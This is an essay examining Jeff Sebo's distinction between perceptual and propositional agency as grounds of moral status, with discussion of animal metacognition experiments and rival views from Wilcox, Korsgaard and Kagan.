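# Jeff Sebo on Perceptual and Propositional Agency as Grounds of Moral Status

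## Moral status and two kinds of agency

The philosopher Jeff Sebo distinguishes propositional agency from perceptual agency in *Agency and Moral Status* (2017), a paper in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*. A propositional agent acts on judgments about what there is reason to do, while a perceptual agent acts on perceptions of things as something to pursue or avoid. Sebo argues that perceptual agency is common among animals and that many humans have both kinds. He concludes that insofar as humans and other animals exercise the same kind of agency, they have the same kind of moral status. The 2024 report *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* cites the paper, a work of animal ethics, in arguing that agency might make some AI systems matter morally.

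Sebo does not claim that a being must be an agent to have moral status, as Wilcox (2020) points out in *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status*. A creature that could not act at all might still have moral status for some other reason.

### Moral status, moral patients and moral agents

A being has moral status when its interests matter morally for its own sake. Clarke and Savulescu (2021), in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, add that harming such a being is bad in at least one respect, which anyone who wants to justify the harm must take into account. A parked car has no moral status, so someone who scratches it wrongs the owner, not the car. Immanuel Kant put dogs in roughly the same position as the car. He thought that a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work violates no duty to the dog, though he damages his own humanity and may become harder in his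 dealings with people. If the dog has moral status, however, the man has wronged the dog.

In philosophy, a moral patient is a being to whom others can owe duties, and a moral agent is a being that can have duties and answer for its conduct. Most adult humans are both. Infants and people in comas are patients but not agents, since it is plainly possible to wrong them even though they cannot recognise moral claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* explains that people often confuse being a patient with being an agent, because only humans can recognise moral claims and so it seems that only humans can have any.

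According to the best-known proposal, a being has moral status if it is sentient, meaning that it can have experiences that feel good or bad. Jeremy Bentham, writing in the eighteenth century, rejected reason and speech as tests and asked of animals only "Can they suffer?" Sentience is narrower than consciousness, which is having any subjective experience at all; a being that saw shapes and colours but never felt pleasure or pain would be conscious but not sentient. If moral status depends on agency instead of sentience, we have to decide whether animals really act, and philosophers have traditionally tended to deny that they do.

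### The traditional view of agency

In the broadest sense, an agent is anything that can act, but philosophers have usually meant something more demanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard conception goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who explained action in terms of intentional action and tied intentional action closely to acting for a reason. On their early view, a person acts for a reason when a short piece of practical reasoning could make sense of the action. One premise gives the person's goal, and the other gives the person's idea of how to reach it. For example, someone who wants a drink and believes there is water in the kitchen goes to the kitchen.

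That example does not obviously exclude a thirsty dog. The exclusion comes from further claims about what wanting and believing involve. Davidson held that only creatures with language have the relevant attitudes. Harry Frankfurt allowed that there are agents other than persons, but thought that only persons reflect on their motives and care which ones they act on. Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, describes the attention of a "lower animal" as fixed on the world: "Its perceptions are its beliefs and its desires are its will." On her account, a human being can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act, but an animal cannot, and so does not act on reasons in the human way.

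Denying that animals are agents can sound perverse to anyone outside philosophy. The handbook chapter *Animal Agency* begins from the natural reply that some animals hunt, build dams and store food, which certainly looks like acting. Sebo keeps the demanding standard as an account of one kind of agency and adds a second kind, rather than trying to show that dogs or beavers meet that standard. Korsgaard wrote her sentence to mark what animals lack, but it comes close to describing the kind of agency Sebo adds.

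### The two definitions

The following definitions come from Sebo's draft paper *Can Animals Share Agency?*, in which he uses the same distinction to ask whether a person and a dog can do something together.

A person acts as a propositional agent when they act on a *normative judgment*, which is an explicit or implicit judgment about what one has reason to believe, desire or do. In Sebo's example, you act as a propositional agent if you think that you should eat a sandwich and eat it on the basis of that thought.

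A person acts as a perceptual agent when acting on a *normative experience*, a perceptual experience that represents something in one's surroundings as to-be-pursued or to-be-avoided. You may eat the same sandwich simply because it strikes you as to-be-eaten. The two meals would look the same to an onlooker, but different states produce the eating.

Sebo's dog Smoky can act in only one of these ways. Food strikes him as to-be-eaten, and he eats it on that basis whenever he can, never because he thinks that he should.

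A propositional agent must be able to think about its own beliefs, desires and actions, and about its reasons for them. If it wants a sandwich and sees one on the table, it must also have some view about whether it should eat. Sebo argues that this kind of agency requires propositional language and thought, and that there is good reason to think only humans have these. He therefore restricts propositional agency to humans, but adds that other animals may well have language or thought of some other sort. The draft offers little support for either premise, and new experiments could overturn the second, which is empirical.

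Perceptual agency requires much less, only perceptual experience and belief-like and desire-like drives that shape it. For example, when a crust falls from the table, Smoky's hunger and what he has learned about how crusts taste make it appear to him as something to go after, and he goes after it. He doesn't need to think about his hunger or about whether it is a good reason to eat.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether animals have desires proper, with content that represents a goal, or only drives, which may be simpler mechanisms. Sebo's phrase "belief-like and desire-like" covers both views, so he does not need to settle the dispute, but he does need the experience itself to represent the crust as to-be-eaten. How an experience can do this is also an open question. Watzl (2014) argues that some perceptual experiences guide action as well as inform the perceiver, and treats how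 these two roles fit together as an unsolved problem.

Most human action mixes perceptual and propositional agency, and Sebo thinks purely propositional action is rare. He might decide, for good reasons, to take Smoky for a walk and then, during the walk, simply experience him as to-be-walked-with. Similarly, people may decide that they have reason to join a riot and then let their perceptions guide them, seeing bystanders as to-be-punched and trashcans as to-be-thrown-through-windows. Or they may join without deciding to, because they see the riot as to-be-jumped-into.

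Philosophers who study skilled activity have long made a similar point about driving and jazz improvisation, where people respond to the situation without deliberating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that defenders of the standard theory answer that such skills usually serve a longer-term plan, as when a driver is on the way somewhere. This answer also has some force against Sebo, because if human perceptual action nearly always serves a plan, it may differ in kind from what Smoky does with a crust. Plunging into a riot without a plan is therefore a better example for Sebo's purposes than the walk.

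### Reflexes, thermostats and blame

Perceptual agency requires experience as well as perception and drives, so the ability to move is not enough to make something a perceptual agent. When a person touches a hot pan, their hand jerks back before they feel any pain. Nothing appears to them as to-be-avoided when the muscles contract, so the movement is a reflex and not an exercise of perceptual agency. If the same person then avoids the pan because it now looks like something to keep away from, they are exercising perceptual agency.

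A thermostat has something like a goal. It registers a fall in temperature and switches on the heating until the room is warm again. But it has no perceptual experience, so nothing appears to it as to-be-pursued. Barandiaran and colleagues, whose view the Stanford entry describes, credit bacteria with "minimal agency" because bacteria regulate their exchanges with the environment in ways that keep them alive. Sebo's definition of agency is stricter than theirs. *Understanding Artificial Agency*, by Dung, draws a distinction similar to Sebo's, treating goal-directedness and acting for reasons as separate dimensions on which a single system can score differently.

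Because perceptual agency requires experience, its lower boundary is as uncertain as the boundary of consciousness. Nobody can tell just by watching a crab back away from a shock whether the crab experiences anything as to-be-avoided. The definition requires consciousness but includes no condition about pleasure or pain, so it leaves open whether a thing could appear as to-be-avoided to a creature that never felt anything good or bad.

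Perceptual agency is not moral agency either. When Smoky steals a sandwich, he acts but is not to blame. Sebo holds that perceptual agency can support certain rights, such as a right to life, but is not enough for praise or blame. Some philosophers think animals come closer to moral agency. Mark Rowlands argues that some animals are "moral subjects", which can act for moral reasons but lack the understanding that responsibility requires. Ring, in *The Moral Agency of Animals*, objects that Rowlands's moral subjects merely respond to moral reasons, and that Rowlands is wrong to deny animals responsibility. Sebo's definition does not depend on who is right, since an animal that only chases food and flees from predators can be a perceptual agent.

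### Animals that seem to know what they do not know

The claim that only humans are propositional agents is most open to challenge in cases where animals seem to keep track of their own minds. Psychologists call this metacognition, or cognition about cognition. In the usual test, an animal can attempt a problem or decline it. A right answer earns a large reward, a wrong answer earns nothing, and declining earns a smaller, guaranteed reward. An animal that declines mainly when it is likely to be wrong appears to recognize when it does not know the answer.

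In *Uncertainty monitoring in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)*, Loconsole, Schnell and colleagues (2025) gave a test of this type to jays, food-hiding birds of the crow family. Nine birds started and seven finished. While the jay watched, an experimenter put the bird's favourite food under one of two red cups and its second-favourite food under a blue cup to one side. The experimenter then shuffled the red cups, once on easy trials and three or four times on hard ones. The jay could then lift only one cup. Each bird completed 88 trials, half easy and half hard.

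All seven jays beat chance on the easy trials. On the hard trials, Dolci, Jaylo and Poe chose the safe blue cup 71 to 75 percent of the time, more often than chance. When these three gambled on a red cup, they found the food 80 to 83 percent of the time. The other four neither chose the blue cup more often than chance nor gambled reliably well. Godot chose the blue cup on only about 14 percent of hard trials and was right on fewer than 40 percent of his gambles.

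A simpler explanation is that the three cautious birds had come to avoid long shuffles. Loconsole and colleagues reply that birds following such a cue should have done no better than chance when they gambled. This reply is not decisive, because a jay that was good at following cups and also disliked long shuffles would produce the same figures. The accuracy scores also rest on very few gambles. Dolci's percentage works out to ten right out of twelve, and Jaylo's to nine out of eleven. Because the blue cup was always available, there is also no record of how each bird would have done when it had to choose a red one.

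Monkeys provide firmer evidence. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, the animals declined hard memory tests more often than easy ones, and they were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on mandatory ones. The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes related experiments in which rhesus monkeys tended to decline the test after long delays, or when the experimenters had given them nothing to remember.

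Even if some animals register their own uncertainty, that alone would not make them propositional agents. A jay might feel unsure, and the feeling might make the red cups look unappealing and the blue cup look like the one to lift. This would be a normative experience in Sebo's sense, shaped partly by the bird's own uncertainty. The capuchin study *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys* notes that the philosopher Peter Carruthers and others favour a deflationary reading of this kind, on which an animal that looks for information it lacks may simply be responding to uncertainty, without any thought about its own mind. Developmental psychologists draw a comparable line for small children. *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments* describes two- and three-year-olds, along with nonhuman primates, as capable of "procedural" metacognition,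 which means that they notice they lack information and go and get it, or avoid a risky choice. Explicitly judging what one knows is a different ability. Even an animal that explicitly judged that it did not know where the food was would not meet Sebo's requirement unless it also judged that it therefore had reason to pick the blue cup.

Chimpanzees are a harder case. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested whether chimpanzees change their minds about where food is when they meet conflicting evidence. They ran five experiments with 15 to 23 animals each, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*. The chimpanzees kept their first belief when the new evidence was weaker and gave it up when the evidence was stronger, as a formal model of rational belief revision predicts.

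Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* describes a test that went further. A chimpanzee heard something bouncing around inside a box and took it for an apple. When the experimenter pulled out a stone, the chimpanzee immediately switched to the other box, which had looked unpromising. The stone removed the reason for preferring the first box without pointing to the other one.

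Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees explicitly represent evidence and weigh it. If they are right, their finding seriously challenges Sebo's claim. Evidence for a belief is a reason to hold it, and Sebo's definition of a normative judgment includes judgments about what one has reason to believe. A chimpanzee that abandons a box because the evidence for it has been undermined would then be acting on a normative judgment without propositional language.

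Sebo could answer that the box stops looking to-be-opened once the stone appears. An amoeba that follows a chemical trail also responds to evidence in a sense, and nobody supposes that it reflects on the trail. The stone test makes this answer harder to defend but does not refute it. Part of the difficulty is that Sebo's definition allows normative judgments to be implicit. It is hard to say what a chimpanzee would do differently if it implicitly judged that it had reason to open a box, rather than experiencing the box as to-be-opened. Sebo therefore has to distinguish the two by the premise that such judgments need propositional language, which the chimpanzee results put in doubt.

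The restriction of propositional agency to humans looks less secure than it did in 2017. Sebo could drop it without weakening his moral argument much. Chimpanzees would then count as both perceptual and propositional agents, as humans do. Smoky would still be only a perceptual agent, and people would still share that kind of agency with him.

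## The argument from shared agency to shared moral status

Sebo's argument in *Agency and Moral Status* comes down to three premises:

1. Many nonhuman animals are perceptual agents.
2. Many humans are both perceptual and propositional agents.
3. Insofar as two beings exercise the same kind of agency, they have the same kind of moral status.

So insofar as humans act as perceptual agents, they have the same kind of moral status as animals that do.

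Sebo supports the empirical premise about animals by pointing out that perceptual agency requires little, and that experience and drives seem to be widespread among animals. How far they extend is less certain. Lerner and Sebo (2025), in the handbook chapter *Animal Rights*, describe a framework by Jonathan Birch and colleagues for judging whether invertebrates are sentient. Four of its criteria concern the nervous system and four concern behaviour, such as whether an animal flexibly balances avoiding a threat against gaining a reward. Birch and colleagues concluded that octopuses and lobsters should count as sentient under UK animal welfare law, and the government adopted their recommendation in 2022.

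Lerner and Sebo tie perceptual agency more closely to sentience, though a test for sentience is not automatically a test for perceptual agency. They say perceptual agents act on experiences with "positive or negative valences", a condition missing from the definition in Sebo's draft. If a valence is a good or bad feeling, then every perceptual agent is sentient. The argument would then cover no animal that a sentience view leaves out, and its interest would lie in which rights animals have.

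Few people would dispute the premise about humans, since most of us sometimes act without considering whether we should, as when eating crisps. The argument depends mainly on the premise linking agency to moral status, because someone could accept everything Sebo says about human and animal minds and still think that dogs do not matter morally.

One reason to accept the argument from shared agency to shared moral status is that we should treat like cases alike. If acting in a certain way gives a human a moral claim, it should give an animal the same claim, unless they differ in some relevant way. Lerner and Sebo add that perceptual agents have at least a minimal interest in life, liberty and property. A dog that experiences the park as to-be-run-in has something to lose when its owner locks it in a shed. If a human and a dog have the same sort of interest at stake, a right that protects one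 should also protect the other.

### Rights and responsibility without judgment

Sebo summarises what perceptual agency brings in his draft on shared agency. The draft is undated, but he gave a talk called "Can Animals Act Together?" at the 2015 Minding Animals conference in New Delhi, so the summary may be older than the published paper.

According to the draft, perceptual agency is enough for rights to life, liberty and property, but not for a right to autonomy, by which Sebo means a right to make informed decisions or give informed consent. Suppose Sebo's dog Smoky needs an operation. Smoky cannot weigh the risks against the benefits, so the vet does not wrong him by operating without his consent. But if Smoky were healthy and someone asked the vet to put him down for being inconvenient, his right to life would count against it.

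Lerner and Sebo report that for most of the twentieth century even many animal ethicists gave animals only one right, the right not to be made to suffer unnecessarily. On that view, a farmer who painlessly kills a contented cow does not violate her rights. If Sebo is correct and the cow is a perceptual agent, the farmer may well violate the cow's right to life.

Whether an animal's interests give it rights depends partly on what rights are. According to the interest theory, rights protect important interests, and Smoky plausibly has an interest in staying alive. According to the will theory, rights give their holders control over what others owe them, for example by letting them waive a duty, and it is harder to see how Smoky could have that control. Lerner and Sebo think that animals can have rights on either theory, but do not defend this claim in the chapter. They also speak only of a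 "minimal" interest in life, liberty and property, which might support a right that other considerations can easily outweigh.

Sebo divides responsibility in a similar way. Perceptual agents do not deserve praise or blame, but they can be commendable or criticizable, and certain kinds of reward, punishment, virtue and vice can apply to them. If Smoky bites a visitor, it makes no sense to resent him for ignoring a reason he could not consider, but we can still call him bad-tempered and scold him.

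A sceptic might reply that scolding a dog only adjusts its behaviour, like turning down a thermostat. Sebo could answer that we are also criticising what Smoky is like. The visitor appeared to Smoky as to-be-bitten, and a dog that sees harmless people this way has a bad character trait, something a faulty thermostat lacks.

### A person swept into a riot

Suppose a woman leaves a railway station and finds a riot in the street. The crowd draws her in without her deciding to join. She sees a trashcan as to-be-thrown-through-a-window, and she throws it.

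She is acting on normative experiences alone, as a dog might when it joins other dogs chasing a deer. By Sebo's third premise, she and the dog have the same kind of moral status while they act this way. Sebo concludes that people who join a riot like this are not blameworthy for doing so, though they are still criticizable and may be blameworthy for earlier actions that put them in the situation. If the woman had gone to watch the riot knowing how easily crowds carry her away, we could blame her for going. If she had first decided to join and then let her perceptions take over, she would have acted on a judgment at the start, and this excuse would not cover her decision.

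### Dams, pillows and shared action

People also riot together. On the standard view of shared action, two people walk together, rather than just alongside each other, when each intends to walk with the other on condition that the other does the same. If one turns onto 4th Street, they check that the other is still there.

Sebo argues that perceptions can play the same role as these intentions. He and Smoky each experience the other as to-be-walked-with, and Smoky checks that Sebo is coming when he turns left. By contrast, if a neighbourhood cat is going the same way, neither Sebo nor the cat feels any pull to follow the other. Walking together does not require a shared purpose. Sebo may be out so that Smoky can pee, while Smoky is out for the company and adventure.

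To draw moral conclusions from this, Sebo assumes that each participant in a shared action has a right to, or is responsible for, more than their own contribution but less than the whole. He takes the idea from debates about collective actions such as the bombing of Dresden, which killed an estimated 25,000 people. Many of the thousands who took part contributed very little. Holding each of them responsible only for that small contribution seems wrong, but so does holding each responsible for every death.

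On these assumptions, a colony of beavers that builds a dam has a collective right to it. Each beaver also has an individual right to more than the part it worked on, so it would be wrong to keep a beaver away from the rest of the dam on the grounds that other beavers built it.

Sebo then imagines that he has ten dogs that "know" not to tear up his pillows, and comes home to find that they have done so. The dogs are collectively criticizable, and each is criticizable for more than the damage it did. Even if Smoky tore only one corner of one pillow, Sebo could appropriately criticize him more severely than if Smoky had acted alone.

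In a more serious case, a military unit of commanders, soldiers and dogs carries out a strike that kills a family. The commanders know this will happen, but the soldiers do not. We might blame or criticize the commanders for killing knowingly and the soldiers for killing unknowingly. Sebo says our view of the dogs will depend on how we evaluate the mixture of loyalty and aggression that motivated them.

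These examples depend on several assumptions, and Sebo says he is not confident about the moral relevance of shared perceptual agency. The beaver case also depends on what beavers experience. If each beaver simply sees a leak as to-be-plugged, with no sense that it is building anything with the others, then the beavers, like Sebo and the cat, are only working alongside each other, and the dam gives them no shared right of the kind Sebo describes. A beaver might still have a right to the dam it lives behind, but that right would have to come from its own need for the dam or its own work.

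### Capacity or exercise

The owner of the broken window may think Sebo lets the woman in the riot off too lightly. Unlike a dog, she could have stopped to ask herself whether she should throw the trashcan. Sebo can blame her for earlier choices, but this does not answer the objection if she was only walking home.

Her rights raise a similar problem. Suppose a medic wants to sedate her. If for those ten minutes she has only the kind of moral status a dog has, then she has no right to refuse. But the medic could ask her, and she might then think about it and say no. It would be strange if she gained the right only when someone prompted her to think. A jazz pianist absorbed in a solo still has the right to refuse surgery.

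In these cases, it matters whether moral status depends on the kind of agency someone is exercising or the kind they are able to exercise. Sebo's wording suggests the former. In *Agency and Moral Status* he compares humans and animals insofar as they "exercise" the same kind of agency, and in the draft he speaks of humans "if and when" they act exclusively as perceptual agents. He adds that this holds with "several important qualifications", which he does not set out in the draft but which may cover cases like the pianist's. Some qualification is necessary, because a person in dreamless sleep exercises neither kind of agency but clearly still has a right to life.

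The argument is more plausible if rights depend on capacities. The woman and the dog can both act on perceptions, so both have rights to life, liberty and property. The woman can also act on judgments, so she has a right to informed consent, which she keeps during the riot. Sebo would have to give up the claim that she has only the dog's kind of moral status while rioting, but the dog would keep all its rights.

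Responsibility for a particular action might still depend partly on how the action came about. The woman threw the trashcan without judging that she should, and this could make her less blameworthy than someone who planned to break the window. It would not excuse her completely, because she failed to use an ability she had.

Sebo might prefer to talk about the exercise of capacities because, once unused capacities count, an opponent can ask why potential capacities should not count as well. Lerner and Sebo list several views on which all humans have rights because they have the potential or genetic basis for advanced language and reason, or because they could have had these abilities. An infant would then have something in common with adult philosophers that no dog has. This does not seriously threaten the argument about animals, because even if an infant's potential gives it additional rights,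 that does not remove any right Smoky has as a perceptual agent.

Sebo has a harder time showing that perceptual agency gives the woman her right to life. We are confident that she keeps this right while she acts on perception alone. But she is still a person who can make judgments and plans, and her right to life might depend on these abilities. If so, we cannot infer that Smoky has the same right, however similar their behaviour is.

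One solution is to consider humans who cannot act on judgments at all, such as infants and some people with severe cognitive disabilities. They have a right to life even though they cannot judge reasons, so the right cannot depend on that ability. Philosophers call this the argument from species overlap, and Lerner and Sebo report that it is controversial even among supporters of animal rights. Eva Kittay and Alice Crary object that such comparisons with animals describe disabled people in reductive and degrading ways. Lori Gruen warns that the comparisons can lead people to treat the humans worse instead of treating the animals better.

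Sebo's comparison with ordinary adults avoids these objections, since everyone acts on perception some of the time. But every adult in the comparison can also make judgments, so the comparison cannot show what perceptual agency contributes by itself. The appeal to interests is stronger here, because if Smoky has a stake in continuing to run, eat and explore, he has it whether or not any human acts as he does. In that case, though, the argument rests mainly on his interests, and the similarity to humans mainly helps us to take them seriously.

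### How strong the conclusion is

Sebo concludes that humans and dogs have "the same kind of moral status" only in the sense that they share the status that goes with perceptual agency, not that they are equal in every way. Wilcox adds that Sebo accepts that we can't tell how to treat someone just from knowing what kind of status they have. Smoky and his owner may both have a right to liberty, but it is reasonable to keep Smoky on a lead beside a busy road and not to do this to his owner.

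The conclusion also leaves open how strong an animal's rights are. In a review of Shelly Kagan's book *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), Sebo explains that Kagan thinks the ability to set and pursue goals is enough for a being to count morally. But Kagan thinks beings with a greater capacity for agency count for more. A reader could therefore accept that perceptual agency gives a dog a right to life and still agree with Kagan that the dog's right is weaker than a human's.

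Sebo rejects Kagan's hierarchy. He holds that everyone who matters morally matters equally. If we can save either a human or a mouse, perhaps we should save the human because the human has more well-being at stake, but we should not also give the human's well-being extra weight. He defends this view by appealing to the equal consideration of interests and by arguing that bias towards our own species makes our intuitions about such cases unreliable. This argument is separate from the distinction between perceptual and propositional agency, which does not establish his view.

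Wilcox mainly objects that Sebo never makes clear how agency and moral status are related. Wilcox thinks Sebo's argument supports at most the claim that agency is sufficient for moral status, and notes that Sebo does not explicitly draw even this conclusion. He infers that, for Sebo, agency only adds further protections for beings that already have moral status on other grounds.

Wilcox is right that Sebo does not make agency necessary for moral status. Wilcox's further inference is less convincing, given what Sebo says in the draft. A being with a right to life matters morally for its own sake, so if perceptual agency is enough for a right to life, it is also enough for moral status, whether or not the being has some other claim to it. The argument can therefore establish that an animal has moral status but can't rule it out. If we proved that oysters never act on their experiences, we would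 still have to ask whether they can suffer.

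## Rival accounts of agency and moral status in animal ethics

Wilcox holds that agency, by which he means the capacity for intentional action, is both necessary and sufficient for moral status. Almost everyone thinks that a creature in pain matters morally, so his theory faces a serious objection if some sentient animals are not agents. He responds with the Co-Extension Thesis, the claim that all sentient beings are agents and all agents are sentient. On this view, an oyster is either both sentient and an agent or neither.

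### From pleasure to agency and back

Wilcox starts with the theory that an experience is pleasant when it satisfies a final desire, a desire for something for its own sake. Someone who loves cherries enjoys tasting a ripe one. A grower who bites into a cherry only to check whether the crop is ready gets what he wanted, but the taste gives him no pleasure. If the theory is right, any animal that can feel pleasure has final desires.

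A desire needs some guidance before it can lead to action. If you want an apple, for example, you need some idea where to find one. Many philosophers doubt that animals have beliefs, but Wilcox thinks something simpler can provide this guidance. Rats, birds and fish seem to use cognitive maps, which represent where things are without anything like a sentence. People use them too, for example when they can find something in a messy office but couldn't tell someone over the phone where it is. A desire for food and a map of where the food is can together form a motivating reason.

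The animal must also be able to act on that reason, and Wilcox denies that this requires deliberation. A professional tennis player has no time to think about her shots and often cannot reconstruct her reasons afterwards, but it still makes sense to ask why she played a bad shot. If animals respond to their reasons in the same way, sentient animals are agents.

An obvious objection is that humans can step back from a desire and reject it, while an animal just follows whichever desire is strongest. Wilcox borrows Mark Rowlands's reply that people who reflect on their desires may just follow whichever second-order reason is strongest. If so, reflection moves the problem of control up a level without solving it.

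To show the converse, that all agents are sentient, Wilcox argues that agents must have final desires. If you want to open the fridge to get food, you must also want food, and this chain of desires has to end in something you want for its own sake. On the theory of pleasure he uses, satisfying a final desire produces a pleasant feeling, so every agent can have pleasant feelings and is therefore sentient.

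The last step in Wilcox's argument is the weakest. Even if nobody can feel pleasure without having desires, it does not follow that anything with desires can feel pleasure. A father may want his estranged daughter to be happy for her own sake. If she is happy but he never finds out, his desire is satisfied without his feeling anything. He can feel pleasure at other times, but Wilcox has not ruled out a creature that pursues goals and never feels anything when it reaches them. Wilcox considers a bodiless mind that wants only to solve arithmetic problems, but his reply that it would enjoy solving them assumes what he needs to show.

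Inferring desire from pleasure is safer, though you might enjoy a strange fruit you didn't want to taste. Wilcox could reply that the desire arises when you taste it.

Sebo needs neither step, since perceptual agency requires experience by definition. Wilcox tries to prove the more ambitious claim that nothing can act intentionally without feeling.

Wilcox's argument that agency is necessary for moral status has a further problem. A car needs oil, but running dry doesn't matter to the car. He infers that nothing can be good or bad for a being unless it has at least one final desire, and he thinks that only agents have these. But on this argument, desire matters much more than action. A creature might want the sun on its skin and be unable to do anything, even mentally, to bring this about. We would still have some reason to move it out of the shade. Wilcox says he finds it difficult to imagine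 a being with such desires and no agency, but that is a weak argument against the possibility of one.

Wilcox also has to explain how his theory differs from the sentience view, given that it covers exactly the same animals. He answers that the two views differ on interference. Defenders of the sentience view usually object to interfering with an animal only when this makes its life go worse. Wilcox thinks agents should have some authority over what they do, even when they choose badly, though this authority is limited by how well they understand the consequences.

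### Status without rational agency

Natalie Thomas gives agency a smaller role. According to Wilcox, who corresponded with her, she thinks that sentience and self-awareness entail each other and are necessary and sufficient for moral status. For her, agency matters because certain freedoms are part of an agent's well-being. A healthy, well-fed parrot in a tiny cage can do almost nothing it wants to do, and Thomas can say that we wrong it for that reason. On this view, agency only adds to what we owe an animal that already has moral status and is not necessary for that status.

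Thomas, who has also published as Natalie Evans, seems closer to Sebo in her doctoral dissertation, *Agency and Autonomy*. She argues there that many animals deserve direct moral consideration "in virtue of their agency, selfhood and autonomy". But she adds that agency and selfhood are valuable because they allow for experiences that matter to the individual. If experience is what ultimately counts, the dissertation is closer to the view Wilcox reports than it first appears.

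Thomas's claim that sentience and self-awareness go together depends on what self-awareness is. DeGrazia, in *Animal Self-Awareness*, notes that many scholars treat it as a single phenomenon and think recognising oneself in a mirror is a good test for it. Many animals that plainly feel pain would fail that test, so Thomas needs a more basic kind of self-awareness, such as a dog's awareness that the hurting paw is its own.

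Christine Korsgaard thinks that rationality separates humans from other animals, but in *Fellow Creatures* (2018) she argues that we have duties to animals anyway. When I decide to eat lunch, I treat something that is good for me as worth pursuing without qualification, and so I treat myself as an end, a being whose good matters. But lunch is good for me because I am a creature that gets hungry, and dogs get hungry too. Korsgaard concludes that I cannot consistently claim that my good matters and deny that a dog's does. She calls humans "active ends", who make moral laws together, and animals "passive ends", who have rights under those laws.

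Korsgaard holds that a being must be a rational agent to have duties, but can be owed duties without being one. A less demanding form of agency may still be part of what gives animals their moral status. In *Animal Rights*, Lerner and Sebo quote her as saying that sentient animals "perceive the world in valenced ways and act accordingly", and that this makes them ends in themselves. This capacity is very close to what Sebo calls perceptual agency.

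Sebo reviewed Korsgaard's *Fellow Creatures* for the journal *Ethics* in 2019. He doubts that anyone who values anything must value themselves as an end, but he thinks that if Korsgaard's argument works for humans, it works for animals as well. A stricter Kantian could deny even that the argument extends to animals. I might value lunch only because it keeps me able to think and choose, in which case I need not value myself as a hungry animal. Korsgaard calls this restriction arbitrary, and most of us do value food and comfort for more than the way they help us think. But her argument works only if we must value ourselves as animals, and it is not enough that we usually do.

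Sebo and Korsgaard also disagree about humans who cannot reason. Korsgaard calls them "defectively rational", because the human form of life is rational, whereas she calls a dog simply non-rational. Sebo prefers to call these people non-rational too, and to say that they can live well by a standard that fits them. If Korsgaard were right, a defender of human privilege could say that an infant shares in a rational form of life and Smoky does not. Sebo replies that sharing in this form of life doesn't enable the infant to take part in moral lawmaking, so a theory that required this ability for moral status would still exclude the infant.

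### Kagan's hierarchy

Shelly Kagan separates two terms that many philosophers use interchangeably. A being has *standing* if it counts morally at all, and its *status* is how much, or in what way, it counts. He thinks sentience and agency are each enough for standing, and he defines agency as having preferences and acting on them. Neither is necessary, since a being could have standing through the other.

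In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan argues that beings differ in moral status. The features that give a being standing come in degrees, and he thinks we should expect a being with more of them to count for more, unless there is some special reason to think otherwise. One way to apply this is to multiply a being's well-being by its status. If, hypothetically, a person had a status of 1 and a mouse a status of 0.1, a pain that lowered each one's well-being by ten units would count as ten for the person and one for the mouse.

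Kagan also appeals to the case of mice, which have far less well-being than people. If inequality is bad and mice count equally, we seem to have an enormous duty to improve their lives, which he finds absurd. He accepts some uncomfortable results of his own view, such as that severely impaired humans have a lower status than other people, though he thinks the fact that they could have been persons raises it somewhat. Small differences between ordinary adults also seem to imply small differences in status. To avoid this, Kagan sorts everyone into a few broad levels, perhaps five or six, with all ordinary adults on the same one.

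In his review for *Mind* (2020), Sebo distrusts such reactions partly because of bias towards our own species. He argues that we also tend to blame an animal's limited happiness or independence on the animal, when the cause may be the conditions in which it lives. We can't just adjust our judgments upwards, because the same prejudice affects our sense of how far to adjust them. Sebo therefore wants to rely more on general principles. He thinks that the apparent gap in status between a human and a fish would then close entirely.

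This weakens Kagan's case but does not establish equality. Kagan argues in *How to Count Animals, more or less* that appealing to the equal consideration of interests, as Sebo does, begs the question against hierarchy. Their disagreement is about whether equal interests count equally. Kagan's argument from degrees also doesn't depend on anyone's reaction to mice.

Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020), in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, have a better answer to that argument. A person's greater mental capacities already give her more to lose by dying, so if they also raise her status, Kagan counts them twice. In other cases, those capacities seem irrelevant. If a villain forces us to divide a fixed amount of pain between a human and an animal, and both will forget it immediately, it is hard to see why the human's ability to appreciate fine art should matter. Brouwer and van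 der Deijl also doubt that equality would make us servants of mice. Ten dollars might buy expensive cheese for a mouse or a malaria net for a person. The person may gain so much more that we should buy the net, even if we give some priority to the worse off.

Brouwer and van der Deijl also reject Kagan's claim that agency gives a being standing. Kagan understands desires as dispositions to act in ways that tend, given one's beliefs, to bring something about. But Daniel Dennett has argued that even a thermostat has rudimentary beliefs and desires, and moss grows towards the damp and dark. Kagan could avoid giving them standing by requiring conscious desires, but then agency would not extend standing to anything that lacks experience. In correspondence he suggested requiring more complex representations instead. Brouwer and van der Deijl are not convinced that any particular level of complexity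 would make a moral difference.

In *Agential value*, Delon sides with Kagan, arguing that an agent that feels nothing can still benefit from achieving its aims. This claim would matter for AI systems. Delon still has to explain how a life can go well for a being that doesn't experience it.

The thermostat is not a counterexample to Sebo's view, because perceptual agents, unlike thermostats, have experiences. Brouwer and van der Deijl partly support him, since they think the experience of wanting or longing for something matters morally even if it is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. On their view, a creature that saw things as to-be-pursued but never felt pleasure or pain could have moral status. But they would attribute that status to its experience, whether or not it ever acts.

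### Equal standing and different kinds of status

Sebo's review of Kagan seems to conflict with his earlier view. In *Agency and Moral Status*, Sebo ties kinds of moral status to kinds of agency, and in his draft on shared agency he says that perceptual agents do not have the same kinds of rights as propositional agents. In the review, however, he defends what Kagan calls unitarianism, the view that there is only one kind of moral status. Kagan says that hierarchy might consist in people having rights that animals lack, and Sebo thinks people have a right to informed consent that Smoky lacks.

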